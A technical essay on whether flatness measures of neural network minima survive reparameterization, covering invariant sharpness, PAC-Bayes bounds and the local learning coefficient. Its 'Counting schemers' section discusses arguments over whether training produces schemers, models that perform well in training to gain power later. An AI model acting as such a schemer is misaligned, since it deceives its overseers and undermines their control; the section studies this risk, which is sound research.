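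A symmetry that mixes weights can still change adaptive sharpness. Suppose an attention head has a two-dimensional value vector v and output vector o, and the loss is ½(v · o − 1)². At v = o = (1, 0), the sum Σ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ is 2. If we rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, v · o stays the same but the sum drops to 1. Andriushchenko and colleagues list only the scalar rescalings of attention as invariances, but the full set includes every invertible map between value and output.

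The Fisher–Rao norm of Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2019) measures the size of the weights rather than curvature. Its square is θᵀFθ, where θ holds all the weights and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small step in the weights changes the network's predicted distribution. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by k multiplies the output by k to the power of the number of layers, so θᵀFθ depends only on the network's outputs and its depth. In the two-weight case, with the output as the mean of a normal distribution of variance 1, the squared norm is (2ab)² = 4 along the curve. Inserting a third weight c = 1 that multiplies the output leaves the function unchanged but raises the squared norm to (3abc)² = 9. The norm is therefore invariant to symmetries within one architecture, but it can change when the same function is rewritten in another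 architecture.

### Curvature relative to a metric

For relabellings of the whole parameter space, Kristiadi and colleagues give a general solution. At a minimum, the Hessian H transforms by the same rule as the metric G. If J holds the derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old, then

Ĥ = J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹ and Ĝ = J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹

Ĝ⁻¹Ĥ = (JG⁻¹Jᵀ)(J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹) = J(G⁻¹H)J⁻¹

The matrices M and JMJ⁻¹ have the same eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues, trace and determinant of G⁻¹H are the same in every coordinate system. The determinant of H alone can differ, because a change of coordinates multiplies it by (det J⁻¹)².

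We can check this at (10, 0.1). In the original coordinates with the Euclidean metric, G⁻¹H equals H, which has trace 100.01. In the coordinates ln a and ln b, all four entries of the Hessian are 1, and the transformed metric is diag(100, 0.01). The diagonal entries of Ĝ⁻¹Ĥ are 0.01 and 100, so its trace is also 100.01.

At (1, 1), however, the trace is 2 in both coordinate systems. For the two points to agree, the metric itself has to respect the symmetry, so that rescaling turns the metric at one point into the metric at the other. The Euclidean metric does not have this property, but diag(1/a², 1/b²) does. With this metric,

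G⁻¹H = [[1, a²], [b², 1]]

at every minimum. The trace is always 2, and the eigenvalues are always 0 and 2.

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) uses the Fisher matrix F as the metric and defines Riemannian sharpness as Tr(F⁻¹H). F seems a natural choice because it depends on predictions, which symmetries don't change. But Kristiadi and colleagues point out that F is singular in overparameterized networks, so it has no inverse and is not a valid metric. In the two-weight network, F has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries ab, so its determinant is zero. A step along the orbit has zero Fisher length because it changes no prediction.

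Neither of the usual remedies is fully satisfactory. The first is to invert F only in the directions where it isn't zero. At a perfect fit with squared error, H equals F, so the trace then only counts the directions that change the predictions (here, one). The second is damping, which adds λ times the identity matrix to F before inverting. This brings back the Euclidean metric, so the trace again depends on the position along the orbit. For λ = 1, the damped trace is 0.67 at (1, 1) and 0.99 at (10, 0.1).

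Jang, Lee and colleagues (2022) proposed an information-geometric sharpness that compares the change in loss with the change in the predicted distribution, rather than with the change in the weights. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) say in *Flatness After All?* that this work draws on Takeuchi's information criterion, which estimates the generalization gap from n examples as Tr(CH⁻¹)/n, where C is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. C transforms the same way as H, so this trace is invariant under relabelling by the same argument as for G⁻¹H. Jang and colleagues' measure takes a lot of compute, and Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams left it out of their experiments because their networks were too large to compute it for.

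Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, remove the attention symmetries of transformers by treating each orbit as a single point. They define sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a given distance, measured along shortest paths between orbits. In the two-weight network with the metric diag(1/a², 1/b²), the shortest path away from the orbit multiplies both weights by e^s, which gives a loss of ½(e^(2s) − 1)² from every starting point. Replacing e^s with 1 + s gives the kind of step that adaptive sharpness uses, and at s = 0.1 it changes the loss from 0.0245 to 0.0221. Da Silva and colleagues report that the higher-order terms that 1 + s leaves out matter in transformers, and that sharpness correlates strongly with generalization in image and text classifiers when these terms are included.

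| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) | Withstands | Can change under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm × trace, first layer | 1 | 1 | Rescaling whole layers | Rescaling one neuron |
| Relative flatness, first layer | 1 | 1 | Rescaling layers and the layer's own neurons | Rescaling the neurons that feed the layer, unless standardized |
| Average adaptive sharpness, divided by ½ρ² | 2 | 2 | Rescaling single weights | Rotations in attention |
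| Squared Fisher–Rao norm | 4 | 4 | Symmetries of ReLU networks without biases | Adding a layer |
| Tr(G⁻¹H), G Euclidean at first | 2 | 100.01 | Any relabelling, if G is transformed too | Rescaling |
| Tr(G⁻¹H), G = diag(1/a², 1/b²) at first | 2 | 2 | The same relabellings, and rescaling | Choosing another metric |

### Invariance leaves the metric open

Kristiadi and colleagues' result holds for every metric, and they stress that invariance is therefore no reason to prefer the Fisher metric to another. Requiring the metric to respect the symmetries still leaves a wide choice. Suppose G respects them and Tr(G⁻¹H) takes the positive value s at the minima that represent some function. Multiplying G by s/t changes that value to any positive t we choose. The new metric also respects the symmetries, as long as the factor depends only on the function and varies smoothly. An invariant measure can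 therefore assign almost any flatness values to different functions. Invariance guarantees that equal functions get equal values, but it doesn't determine which of two different functions should count as flatter.

Ahmed and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent and with Adam. Adam's minima were sharper than those of stochastic gradient descent by the Euclidean trace (1,158 against 826) but flatter by the paper's estimate of Riemannian sharpness (226,738 against 386,247).

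Andriushchenko and colleagues show the same problem in a model where the right answer is known. A diagonal linear network predicts with a vector β whose entries are products uᵢvᵢ, so it amounts to many copies of the two-weight case. When they scale the perturbations by the square root of the ratio between paired weights, the average-case sharpness is the sum of the |βᵢ| and the worst-case sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. Both are invariant under rescaling, but they can rank functions in opposite orders. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) has a sum and maximum of 1, while (½, ½, ½, ½) has a sum of 2 and a maximum of ½. The right measure depends on the data, because the sum is the better guide if the true relation involves only a few inputs and the maximum is better if it involves many.

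Shoham and colleagues argue that whether a flat minimum is better also depends on the goal. Suppose a calibrated model, whose predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, has a single weight and curvature h at the best setting. With n examples, the estimated weight scatters around the best one with variance of about 1/(nh), so a sharp minimum is better for recovering the weight itself. But the expected excess loss is ½h × 1/(nh) = 1/(2n), which doesn't depend on h. The training loss is, on average, below the loss at the best setting by the same amount. Each direction therefore adds 1/n to the generalization gap regardless of its curvature, and the total depends only on n and the number of directions.

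With weight decay, a penalty of strength λ on squared weights, a direction with curvature h counts as the fraction h/(h + λ). Shoham and colleagues call the total, Tr(H(H + λI)⁻¹), the soft rank. It is not invariant under rescaling. In the two-weight network with λ = 1, it takes the same two values as the damped Fisher trace, 0.67 and 0.99. Shoham and colleagues reply that weight decay already breaks the symmetry, because two settings with the same function but different norms incur different penalties. As λ goes to zero, the soft rank approaches the ordinary rank, which rescaling can't change. The soft rank also can't exceed the number of weights, so rescaling can't make it arbitrarily large.

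### Whether the invariant measures predict generalization

The most favourable results come from small convolutional networks. In 2019, Petzka and colleagues trained LeNet5, a five-layer network, on CIFAR-10 nine times with each of 16 combinations of initialization and batch size. Their layer-scaled trace had a correlation of 0.91 with the generalization gap. Rescaling the layers by random factors between 5 and 25 did not change this correlation, but it almost eliminated the correlation for the plain Hessian measures.

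The repair therefore works against deliberate rescaling. A later comparison by Petzka and colleagues gives evidence on whether it also helps with ordinary trained networks. Across 110 minima of LeNet5 on CIFAR-10, relative flatness correlated more strongly with the generalization gap than did the Hessian trace, the norm of the weights, the Fisher–Rao norm or a measure derived from PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the test error of randomly perturbed networks. The Fisher–Rao norm, the only other invariant measure, had the weakest correlation. In a separate test on artificial data, the correlation for relative flatness disappeared when nearby points often had different labels, as their theory predicts.

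Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on much larger models. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. Among 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, so sharper models did no worse and sometimes did better.

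The results were similar for fine-tuned models. The first group was CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, and 71 versions of it fine-tuned on ImageNet. Sharpness did not identify the best models on ordinary test images, and the sharper models consistently made fewer errors on three collections of drawings and other unusual images. The second group was 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their error rates on one set of trick questions ranged from 45% to 95%, but no correlation with sharpness exceeded 0.04.

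The learning rate likely explains the CLIP result. Higher learning rates tend to produce flatter minima, but in fine-tuning they also do more damage to the pretrained features that help with unusual images. The flatter models would then do worse, but flatness wouldn't be the cause. When a high learning rate helps, as it can when residual networks train from scratch, the same mechanism produces the familiar positive correlation between flatness and performance.

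To check whether the size of the models or the dataset explained these results, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, keeping only those with at most 1% training error. Sharpness and test error correlated strongly among residual networks trained with the same image augmentations. Across all the residual networks, the correlation was only 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. For the vision transformers it fell to −0.68. Adaptive sharpness is not invariant under all the symmetries of attention, so these tests are inconclusive for networks with attention layers. But residual networks have none, and their overall correlation was still weak.

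Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams controlled the comparison more tightly. For each of ten random seeds, they started every training method from the same weights and presented the data in the same order. These are their averages for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Test accuracy | Relative flatness κ | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 34.6 | 0.032 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 59.8 | 0.065 |
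| Sharpness-aware minimization | 79.4% | 75.1 | 0.107 |
| Augmented images | 88.6% | 2,903 | 3.94 |
| Augmented images and sharpness-aware minimization | 90.8% | 4,971 | 5.57 |

The most accurate networks were also the sharpest by both invariant measures. There were exceptions. Weight decay made the network sharper with almost no gain in accuracy, and on TinyImageNet, a larger dataset, sharpness-aware minimization alone lowered the Fisher–Rao norm and raised accuracy. Still, these results show that a lower value of an invariant measure does not always mean better generalization.

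These results are weaker evidence that sharpness itself is beneficial. Adding the reported generalization gaps to the test accuracies gives a training accuracy of about 100% for plain training and 97.7% for the last row of the table. As Granziol argued, curvature shrinks as a network becomes more confident on its training data, and scaling by the weights doesn't remove this effect. For the single-weight loss ln(1 + e^(−w)), the product of w² and the curvature still falls from 0.42 at w = 2 to 0.0045 at w = 10. Much of the hundredfold difference in the table may therefore reflect how confidently each network fits its training set.

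Andriushchenko and colleagues tried to remove the effect of confidence by dividing the outputs for each image by their standard deviation across classes, but the overall correlations remained poor. Confidence can also mislead about robustness to adversarial inputs, which are designed to cause errors. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) describes flat regions in which a model is confidently wrong.

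A separate experiment by Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams avoids part of this difficulty. They trained small networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all training and test points correctly, but both invariant measures rose as the gap narrowed. Sharpness here seems to reflect how tightly the decision boundary has to fit between the classes. A tight boundary may come from memorizing wrong labels, or the task may require one.

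Ahmed and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their Fisher-based measure, arguing that stochastic gradient descent generalizes because it favours minima that are flat in this sense. On MNIST, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased their sharpness estimate from 388 to 71,656 and lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 97.7%. But the estimate was about 430 to 500 times the Euclidean trace in all six of their batch-size settings, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It therefore ranked the settings exactly as the Euclidean trace did, so these runs can't show any benefit from the Fisher metric. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is only approximately invariant, because it keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix.

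Their other evidence is mixed. On CIFAR-10, the highest learning rate gave the lowest sharpness and the worst accuracy, 60.9%, which they attribute to unstable training. They also say their bound on the generalization gap grows with sharpness, but the printed formula has sharpness in the denominator. Taken literally, the bound shrinks as sharpness grows, which favours sharp minima.

The soft rank has the highest rank correlation in these studies. Shoham and colleagues trained three small architectures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, varying the weight decay, batch size, learning rate and amount of data. They computed the measures from the training data alone, using the Fisher matrix F in place of the Hessian. Kendall's correlation with the generalization gap was 0.84 for the soft rank, 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the largest eigenvalue. A related measure based on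 the determinant of F/λ + I had a correlation of 0.82.

This supports the idea of counting directions instead of adding up their steepness, but some of the advantage may come from the weight decay λ. Weight decay varied between runs and affects generalization directly, and λ appears in the soft rank and the determinant measure but not in the trace or the largest eigenvalue. A comparison at fixed weight decay would be more convincing. Shoham and colleagues also found that the soft rank becomes less reliable as overfitting increases.

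### A measure defined on behaviour

All these measures start from the weights and then try to remove the dependence on parameterization. In *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026), Bennett proposes a measure that starts from the function instead. This measure, "weakness", is the volume of completions compatible with the learned function, in the learner's own language. Roughly, a function is weak if it leaves many possibilities open beyond what it has to settle. Weakness depends only on what the network does, so symmetries of the weights can't change it. Bennett proves that choosing the weakest function is optimal in the worst case if future tasks are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

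Bennett compared the measures on 100 networks with the same architecture and training. On MNIST, generalization had a correlation of +0.374 with weakness (p = 0.00012) and −0.226 with sharpness, but did not correlate significantly with a measure of simplicity (p = 0.848). On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the correlation with weakness was +0.384, and simplicity was also somewhat predictive.

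These effects are real but small. A correlation of 0.374 accounts for about 14% of the variation between networks, and one of −0.226 for about 5%. With 100 networks, the 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 0.19 to 0.53 for weakness and from −0.40 to −0.03 for sharpness. The intervals overlap widely in absolute value, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that weakness is the stronger predictor. The negative correlation for sharpness means that flatter networks generalized slightly better, as the flat-minima argument predicts. MNIST is so easy that networks with the same architecture and training usually differ little in accuracy. Finding out whether the result extends beyond small image tasks would require a test on larger models, such as the transformers on which adaptive sharpness failed.

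Bennett nevertheless concludes that weakness causes generalization and that flatness is only a confounder. He argues in part that reparameterization can inflate the Hessian by two orders of magnitude without changing any prediction, so curvature can't cause anything. This repeats Dinh and colleagues' counterexample, and it doesn't rule out that curvature in the coordinates used for training influences which function gradient descent reaches.

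Bennett reports that a generalization advantage of large-batch training on MNIST shrank from 1.6% with 2,000 training images to 0.02% with 60,000, and concludes that a quantity whose predictive power depends on the amount of data is not a cause. But regularization also matters less as data accumulate, because the data rule out most of the bad functions. The same argument would therefore imply that regularization does not cause better generalization, when it clearly does if data are scarce.

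The evidence for weakness is also a correlation. To support the causal claim, an experiment would have to change weakness while holding other properties of the networks fixed, and check whether generalization changes with it. Weakness also still depends on some choices of description. The volume of a set of completions is defined only after choosing a language to describe them and a way to measure sets of them, and different choices could rank the same two functions differently.

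## Volume, priors and counting arguments

A claim that most networks of some kind behave in a certain way needs a measure, a rule that assigns volume or probability to regions of parameter space. Suppose a model has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, every value fits the training data, and behaviour A occurs whenever θ is below 0.1. If we choose θ uniformly, A occurs 10% of the time. If we choose √θ uniformly, A occurs whenever √θ is below about 0.316, or 31.6% of the time. If we choose θ² uniformly, A occurs 1% of the time. We can't avoid choosing a measure by counting parameter settings, because infinitely many lead to A and infinitely many don't.

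Changing coordinates does not change a probability if the density is transformed to match. Choosing θ uniformly from [0, 1] is the same as choosing u = √θ with density 2u, so the probability that u < 0.316 is 0.316² ≈ 0.1, the same as the probability that θ < 0.1. The answers differ only when someone assumes a uniform distribution in the new coordinates, which is a new assumption about the model.

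### Moving the prior with the parameters

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over the weights before any data. The posterior reweights each setting by how well it predicts the data. If ψ = φ(θ), a density p over θ becomes

p̂(ψ) = p(θ) · |det J⁻¹|

where J again holds the derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old. The determinant compensates for the stretching of volume, so every region keeps its probability. Predictions don't depend on the coordinates, so the posterior density picks up the same factor as the prior, and posterior probabilities stay the same too. The KL divergence of a distribution q from p is the average of ln(q/p) under q. It is also invariant, because the factor appears in both densities and cancels.

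Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the most probable weight setting depends on the parameterization. For example, suppose a coin has an unknown probability θ of heads, with a uniform prior on θ. After one head and one tail, the posterior density is 6θ(1 − θ), which peaks at θ = 0.5. In the coordinate u = √θ, the same posterior has density 12u³(1 − u²), which peaks at θ = u² = 0.6. The peak changes, but in both coordinates the probability that θ is below 0.5 is 0.5, and the KL divergence between posterior and prior is 0.125 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). This matters for weight decay because training with it amounts to looking for the peak of a posterior density with a Gaussian prior.

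Kristiadi and colleagues correct for the shift in a density's peak under a change of coordinates by dividing the density by √det G and transforming the metric G with the coordinates. If θ = u² and G = 1 in the coordinate θ, then G = 4u² in the coordinate u, and dividing by √det G = 2u moves the peak back to u² = 0.5.

The same oversight can distort comparisons between models. Statisticians compare models by their marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Kristiadi and colleagues computed a common approximation to its logarithm for a trained network and got −212.7 in ordinary coordinates. After they rewrote the network with weight normalization, the naive calculation gave −227.1, although the loss had not changed. Comparing these values directly would favour the first version of the network over the second by a factor of about 1.8 million, even though they are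 the same network.

The Jeffreys prior is the usual candidate for a prior determined by the model itself. Its density is proportional to √det F, where F is the Fisher matrix, and it describes the same distribution in every coordinate system. But F is singular in overparameterized networks. The density is therefore zero and can't be normalized, so we have to choose the measure another way.

### Description length and PAC-Bayes bounds

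Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that weights at a flat minimum take fewer bits to describe. Hinton and Van Camp had published a related argument in 1993, in which a sender draws weights at random from a distribution Q around the minimum and transmits them to a receiver who knows the prior P. The sender can use the random draw to encode unrelated data, so those bits are subtracted from the description length of the weights, leaving KL(Q‖P). *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) applies this "bits-back" argument with Q uniform over a neighbourhood of the trained weights. If P is also uniform, the description length is the logarithm of the ratio of the total volume to the neighbourhood's volume, so a larger neighbourhood means a shorter description.

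PAC-Bayes bounds turn the same quantity into a guarantee about new data. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1, that the n training examples are independent, and that we chose P before seeing them. One standard version then holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once:

average test loss ≤ average training loss + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

Both averages are over weights drawn from Q. If Q is Gaussian with variance σ² around a minimum, the average training loss is about ½σ²Tr(H) above the loss at the minimum. When the minimum is flat, σ can be larger for the same increase in loss, and a larger σ lowers the KL term as long as Q stays narrower than P. This connects flatness to generalization. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) object in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that the posterior around a network's minimum is far from Gaussian. The bound still holds for a Gaussian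 Q, but another shape might make it much tighter.

The bound stays the same under a relabelling that transforms both P and Q, but it can change when a symmetry of the network is applied to Q alone. In the two-weight network, suppose P is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each weight, and Q is Gaussian with centre (1, 1) and standard deviation 0.1 for each weight. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 moves the centre of Q to (10, 0.1) and changes its standard deviations to 1 and 0.01. Q still gives the same distribution over functions, but its KL divergence from P rises from 4.6 to 54.1 nats.

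The bound therefore still holds at rescaled minima. It is looser at (10, 0.1), but we can use the smallest value that any equivalent setting gives. The choice of P is harder to settle. If P has standard deviations of 10 for a and 0.1 for b, the two values swap, giving 54.1 nats at (1, 1) and 4.6 at (10, 0.1). The bound is valid for any prior chosen in advance, but it is tight only if that prior favours functions that fit the data. The defence of flatness thus assumes that ordinary prior distributions over ordinary weights favour functions that generalize.

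Defenders of flatness can also reply that an odd parameterization hides complexity in the map from weights to functions. A full description has to include that map, and a map built to flatten one bad minimum takes a long description. This is a good answer to the relabelling that Dinh and colleagues confine to a small ball, because its description has to locate the ball. But it doesn't answer weight normalization, which takes one line to describe, or symmetries, which don't change the map. Within one parameterization, the map adds the same length to every function's description, so including it can't change which function has the shorter one.

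Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single weight w between 0 and 1 in which volume favours the complex function:

f(x) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

Here f₁ is a simple rule and f₂ is a random lookup table. A uniformly chosen w lands within 1% of the lookup table 56% of the time and within 1% of the simple rule 0.13% of the time. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived because the weights of a real network seem to act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made answers. That is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition and leave it to future work to establish.

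### The local learning coefficient

The volume of a low-loss region depends on the coordinates, but the rate at which it shrinks is more robust. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, studies models in which many weight settings give the same function. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero,

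V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. A small λ means the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby settings do almost equally well. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. If the Hessian has full rank, λ is half the number of weights.

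| Loss | Volume uniform in | V(ε) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ² | θ | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| θ⁴ | θ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| θ² = η⁶, with θ = η³ | η | 2ε^(1/6) | 1/6 |
| θ² = η⁶, with θ = η³ | θ, which is density 3η² in η | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |

For L = θ², the loss is at most ε when θ lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. When ε falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, this length shrinks from 0.02 to 0.0002, while for L = θ⁴ it shrinks only from 0.2 to 0.02.

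Lau and colleagues prove that λ is invariant under smooth relabellings with smooth inverses. Such a relabelling multiplies small volumes by |det J|, which stays between two positive constants c₁ and c₂ near the minimum. The new volume therefore lies between c₁V(ε) and c₂V(ε), so it shrinks at the same rate as V(ε). The constant c can change, though. In the two-weight network, the low-loss strip is about seven times narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1). Curvature measures this difference, but λ is ½ at both points.

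The map θ = η³ is smooth and invertible, but its inverse isn't smooth at zero, so the proof doesn't apply. With a uniform density in η, λ drops from 1/2 to 1/6. If we instead carry the uniform density in θ over to η, it becomes 3η², and integrating it over the low-loss interval gives 2ε^(1/2) again. In general, a loss of u^(2k) with a density proportional to |u|^h has λ = (h + 1)/(2k). Here k is 3, and h is 0 for the uniform density and 2 for the transformed one.

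Suppose a programmer stores η, cubes it inside the network to get the weight θ, and initializes η from a standard Gaussian. The weight then starts within 0.001 of zero 8% of the time, compared with 0.08% if the programmer draws θ directly from the same Gaussian. Both probabilities are correct, because they are computed under different measures on θ.

Symmetries also preserve λ, since each smooth symmetry is an invertible map that leaves the loss unchanged. But two parameter settings that compute the same function can have different λ if no symmetry maps one to the other. Take a linear neuron with one incoming weight a, two outgoing weights b and c, and a target of zero for both outputs. Up to a constant, the loss is a²(b² + c²). The settings (a, b, c) = (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) both output zero for every input. Near the first, only a has to stay close to zero to keep the loss small, so λ is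 1/2. Near the second, both b and c have to, so λ is 1.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, use this effect in deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinearity, to generate weight settings that compute the same function but have different, exactly known local learning coefficients. The coefficient therefore describes a way of implementing a function within an architecture, and we can't determine it from the function alone.

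### What the estimators inherit

For most networks, nobody knows how to compute λ exactly, so researchers estimate it. The estimator of Lau and colleagues samples weights w around the trained weights w*, with probability density proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²), where β = 1/ln n

It then multiplies the average rise in loss by nβ. The term with γ keeps the samples near w* in Euclidean distance. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the result converges to λ for suitable γ.

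Euclidean distance affects the result. In a direction with curvature h, the formula gives ½h/(h + γ/nβ). The sum over directions is half the soft rank of Shoham and colleagues, with γ/nβ in place of the weight decay. In the two-weight network with γ/nβ = 1, the quadratic approximation gives 0.33 at (1, 1) and 0.495 at (10, 0.1), although the true value is 0.5 at both. The difference vanishes only as γ/nβ goes to zero.

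Lau and colleagues tested the estimator by rescaling two layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimates stayed the same. But they adjusted the sampler's steps by hand for each factor, because the unadjusted sampler would have needed impractically small steps. The test shows that the estimate is stable if we know the original coordinates, but a user who receives a network with unknown scales doesn't know them.

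Hitchcock and Hoogland checked five samplers against known coefficients in deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size. But many runs of the standard one, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient steps, diverged at those step sizes. Samplers that adapt the step to each weight worked over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked pairs of networks correctly. When started from the most degenerate minima, the standard sampler underestimated the coefficient. It was accurate at more typical minima, where the adaptive samplers overestimated. A difference between two estimates can therefore come from the sampler rather than from λ.

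The estimate also depends on γ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports a log-linear relationship between the two for a single trained model, and recommends keeping the sampler settings fixed in any comparison. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) treats the size of the sampled region as a scale, so a feature should persist at several sizes before we trust it.

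At large scale, the sampler may not measure the loss landscape at all. In the tests in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), the loss gradient was typically about 100,000 times smaller than the noise in each step. The trained model had a loss of 1.38 nats, but the average sampled loss was 10.56, which is what a model would get by guessing evenly among about 39,000 tokens. Removing the gradient raised the sampled loss only to 11.59. Much stronger localization brought it down to 1.41, but also gave the Euclidean term more influence over the samples.

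Comparisons with fixed settings on smaller networks have been more informative. Lau and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to lower estimates and better test accuracy. Such networks normally use batch normalization, so larger weights alone would lower the curvature and therefore the estimate. But stronger L2 regularization, which shrinks the weights, also came with lower estimates, so weight scale can't explain the whole pattern.

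### Counting schemers

An argument about AI alignment also depends on the choice of measure. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether training could produce schemers, which are models that perform well in training to gain power later. In the strict counting argument, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, because any such goal can be a reason to do well in training. On this argument, more possible schemers than non-schemers get high reward, so training will probably select a schemer.

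Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial probability until someone gives a reason against it. The strict version could fail because training may favour one class of models over another. If Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican one, and we don't know which food he prefers, spreading our probability evenly over restaurants gives 91% for Chinese food, but spreading it over cuisines gives 50%, which is the same ambiguity as with θ and √θ.

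*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) shows that the same reasoning makes a false prediction. For example, a network can learn to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data, and almost all of them fail on new sums. Counting functions therefore predicts that the network will fail too, but it generalizes. Networks can represent the bad functions, so a limit on what they can represent doesn't explain this result. Researchers have deliberately trained "poisoned" networks that fit the training data and do no better than chance on new examples.

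Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possibility when we know of no reason to favour one. They consider a restriction proposed by the philosopher Michael Huemer, under which indifference applies only to variables that explain the others. They argue that even the restricted principle would not apply to goals, because a goal summarises a system's behaviour and doesn't explain it. They conclude that the probability of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less.

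Belrose and Pope's objection to the strict counting argument succeeds, since nothing about training makes each goal equally likely. But their 0.1% probability of scheming doesn't follow, because refuting an argument for scheming only removes one reason to expect it. A probability that low needs positive evidence. They offer some, such as that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns which functions training favours, but they only sketch it.

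In the discussion of the essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and others reply that one should count programs or weight settings instead of functions. Suppose every program has 20 bits. A function that needs 8 of them leaves 12 free, so 4,096 programs compute it. A function that needs 15 leaves 5 free, so only 32 programs compute it. A program chosen uniformly at random is therefore 128 times as likely to compute the simpler function. This way of counting predicts that networks generalize, so the addition example doesn't refute it.

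The reply makes the argument coherent, but the conclusion now depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose there are 1,000 schemer goals and one intended goal. If each schemer takes 8 more bits to specify than the model with the intended goal, the schemers together are 1,000/256 = 3.9 times as probable as that model. If each takes 12 more bits, they are only 0.24 times as probable. A difference of four bits therefore reverses the conclusion, and the bit counts depend on the choice of programming language or architecture.

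Carlsmith gives two reasons to think that schemers gain little from having simpler goals. The first is that if a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of its capacity for 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each takes at most a millionth of the total. But that is still a million parameters, and under a uniform count over weights, freeing that many could outweigh any difference in the number of goals. The second reason is stronger. A capable model needs to understand the intended goal whether or not it pursues it, so pursuing it adds only the complexity of connecting this concept to the model's motivation.

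*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a blog post, uses Bertrand's paradox to argue against indifference. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if we choose its endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint. One reader commented that minds that value human happiness occupy a small share of almost any space we might choose. The response was that this is a counting argument about counting arguments, which is correct, because "almost any" needs a measure over the possible spaces.

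### Drawing a trained network at random

Counting over weights is well defined if we use the initialization distribution as the measure. Under a uniform measure, low-loss regions can have infinite volume. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the probability that a random initialization would already behave like a given trained network. They define a neighbourhood of the trained weights in which the network's predictions differ from the original ones by less than 0.01 nats of KL divergence on average. They then pick random directions from the trained weights, find the distance in each at which the divergence reaches this limit, and combine the distances into a volume weighted by the Gaussian initialization density.

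For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, the estimate is 1 in 10^360,000,000. Accounting for equivalent orderings of neurons barely changes this figure. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 10^2,568 such orderings, which reduces the exponent of 360 million by only 2,568.

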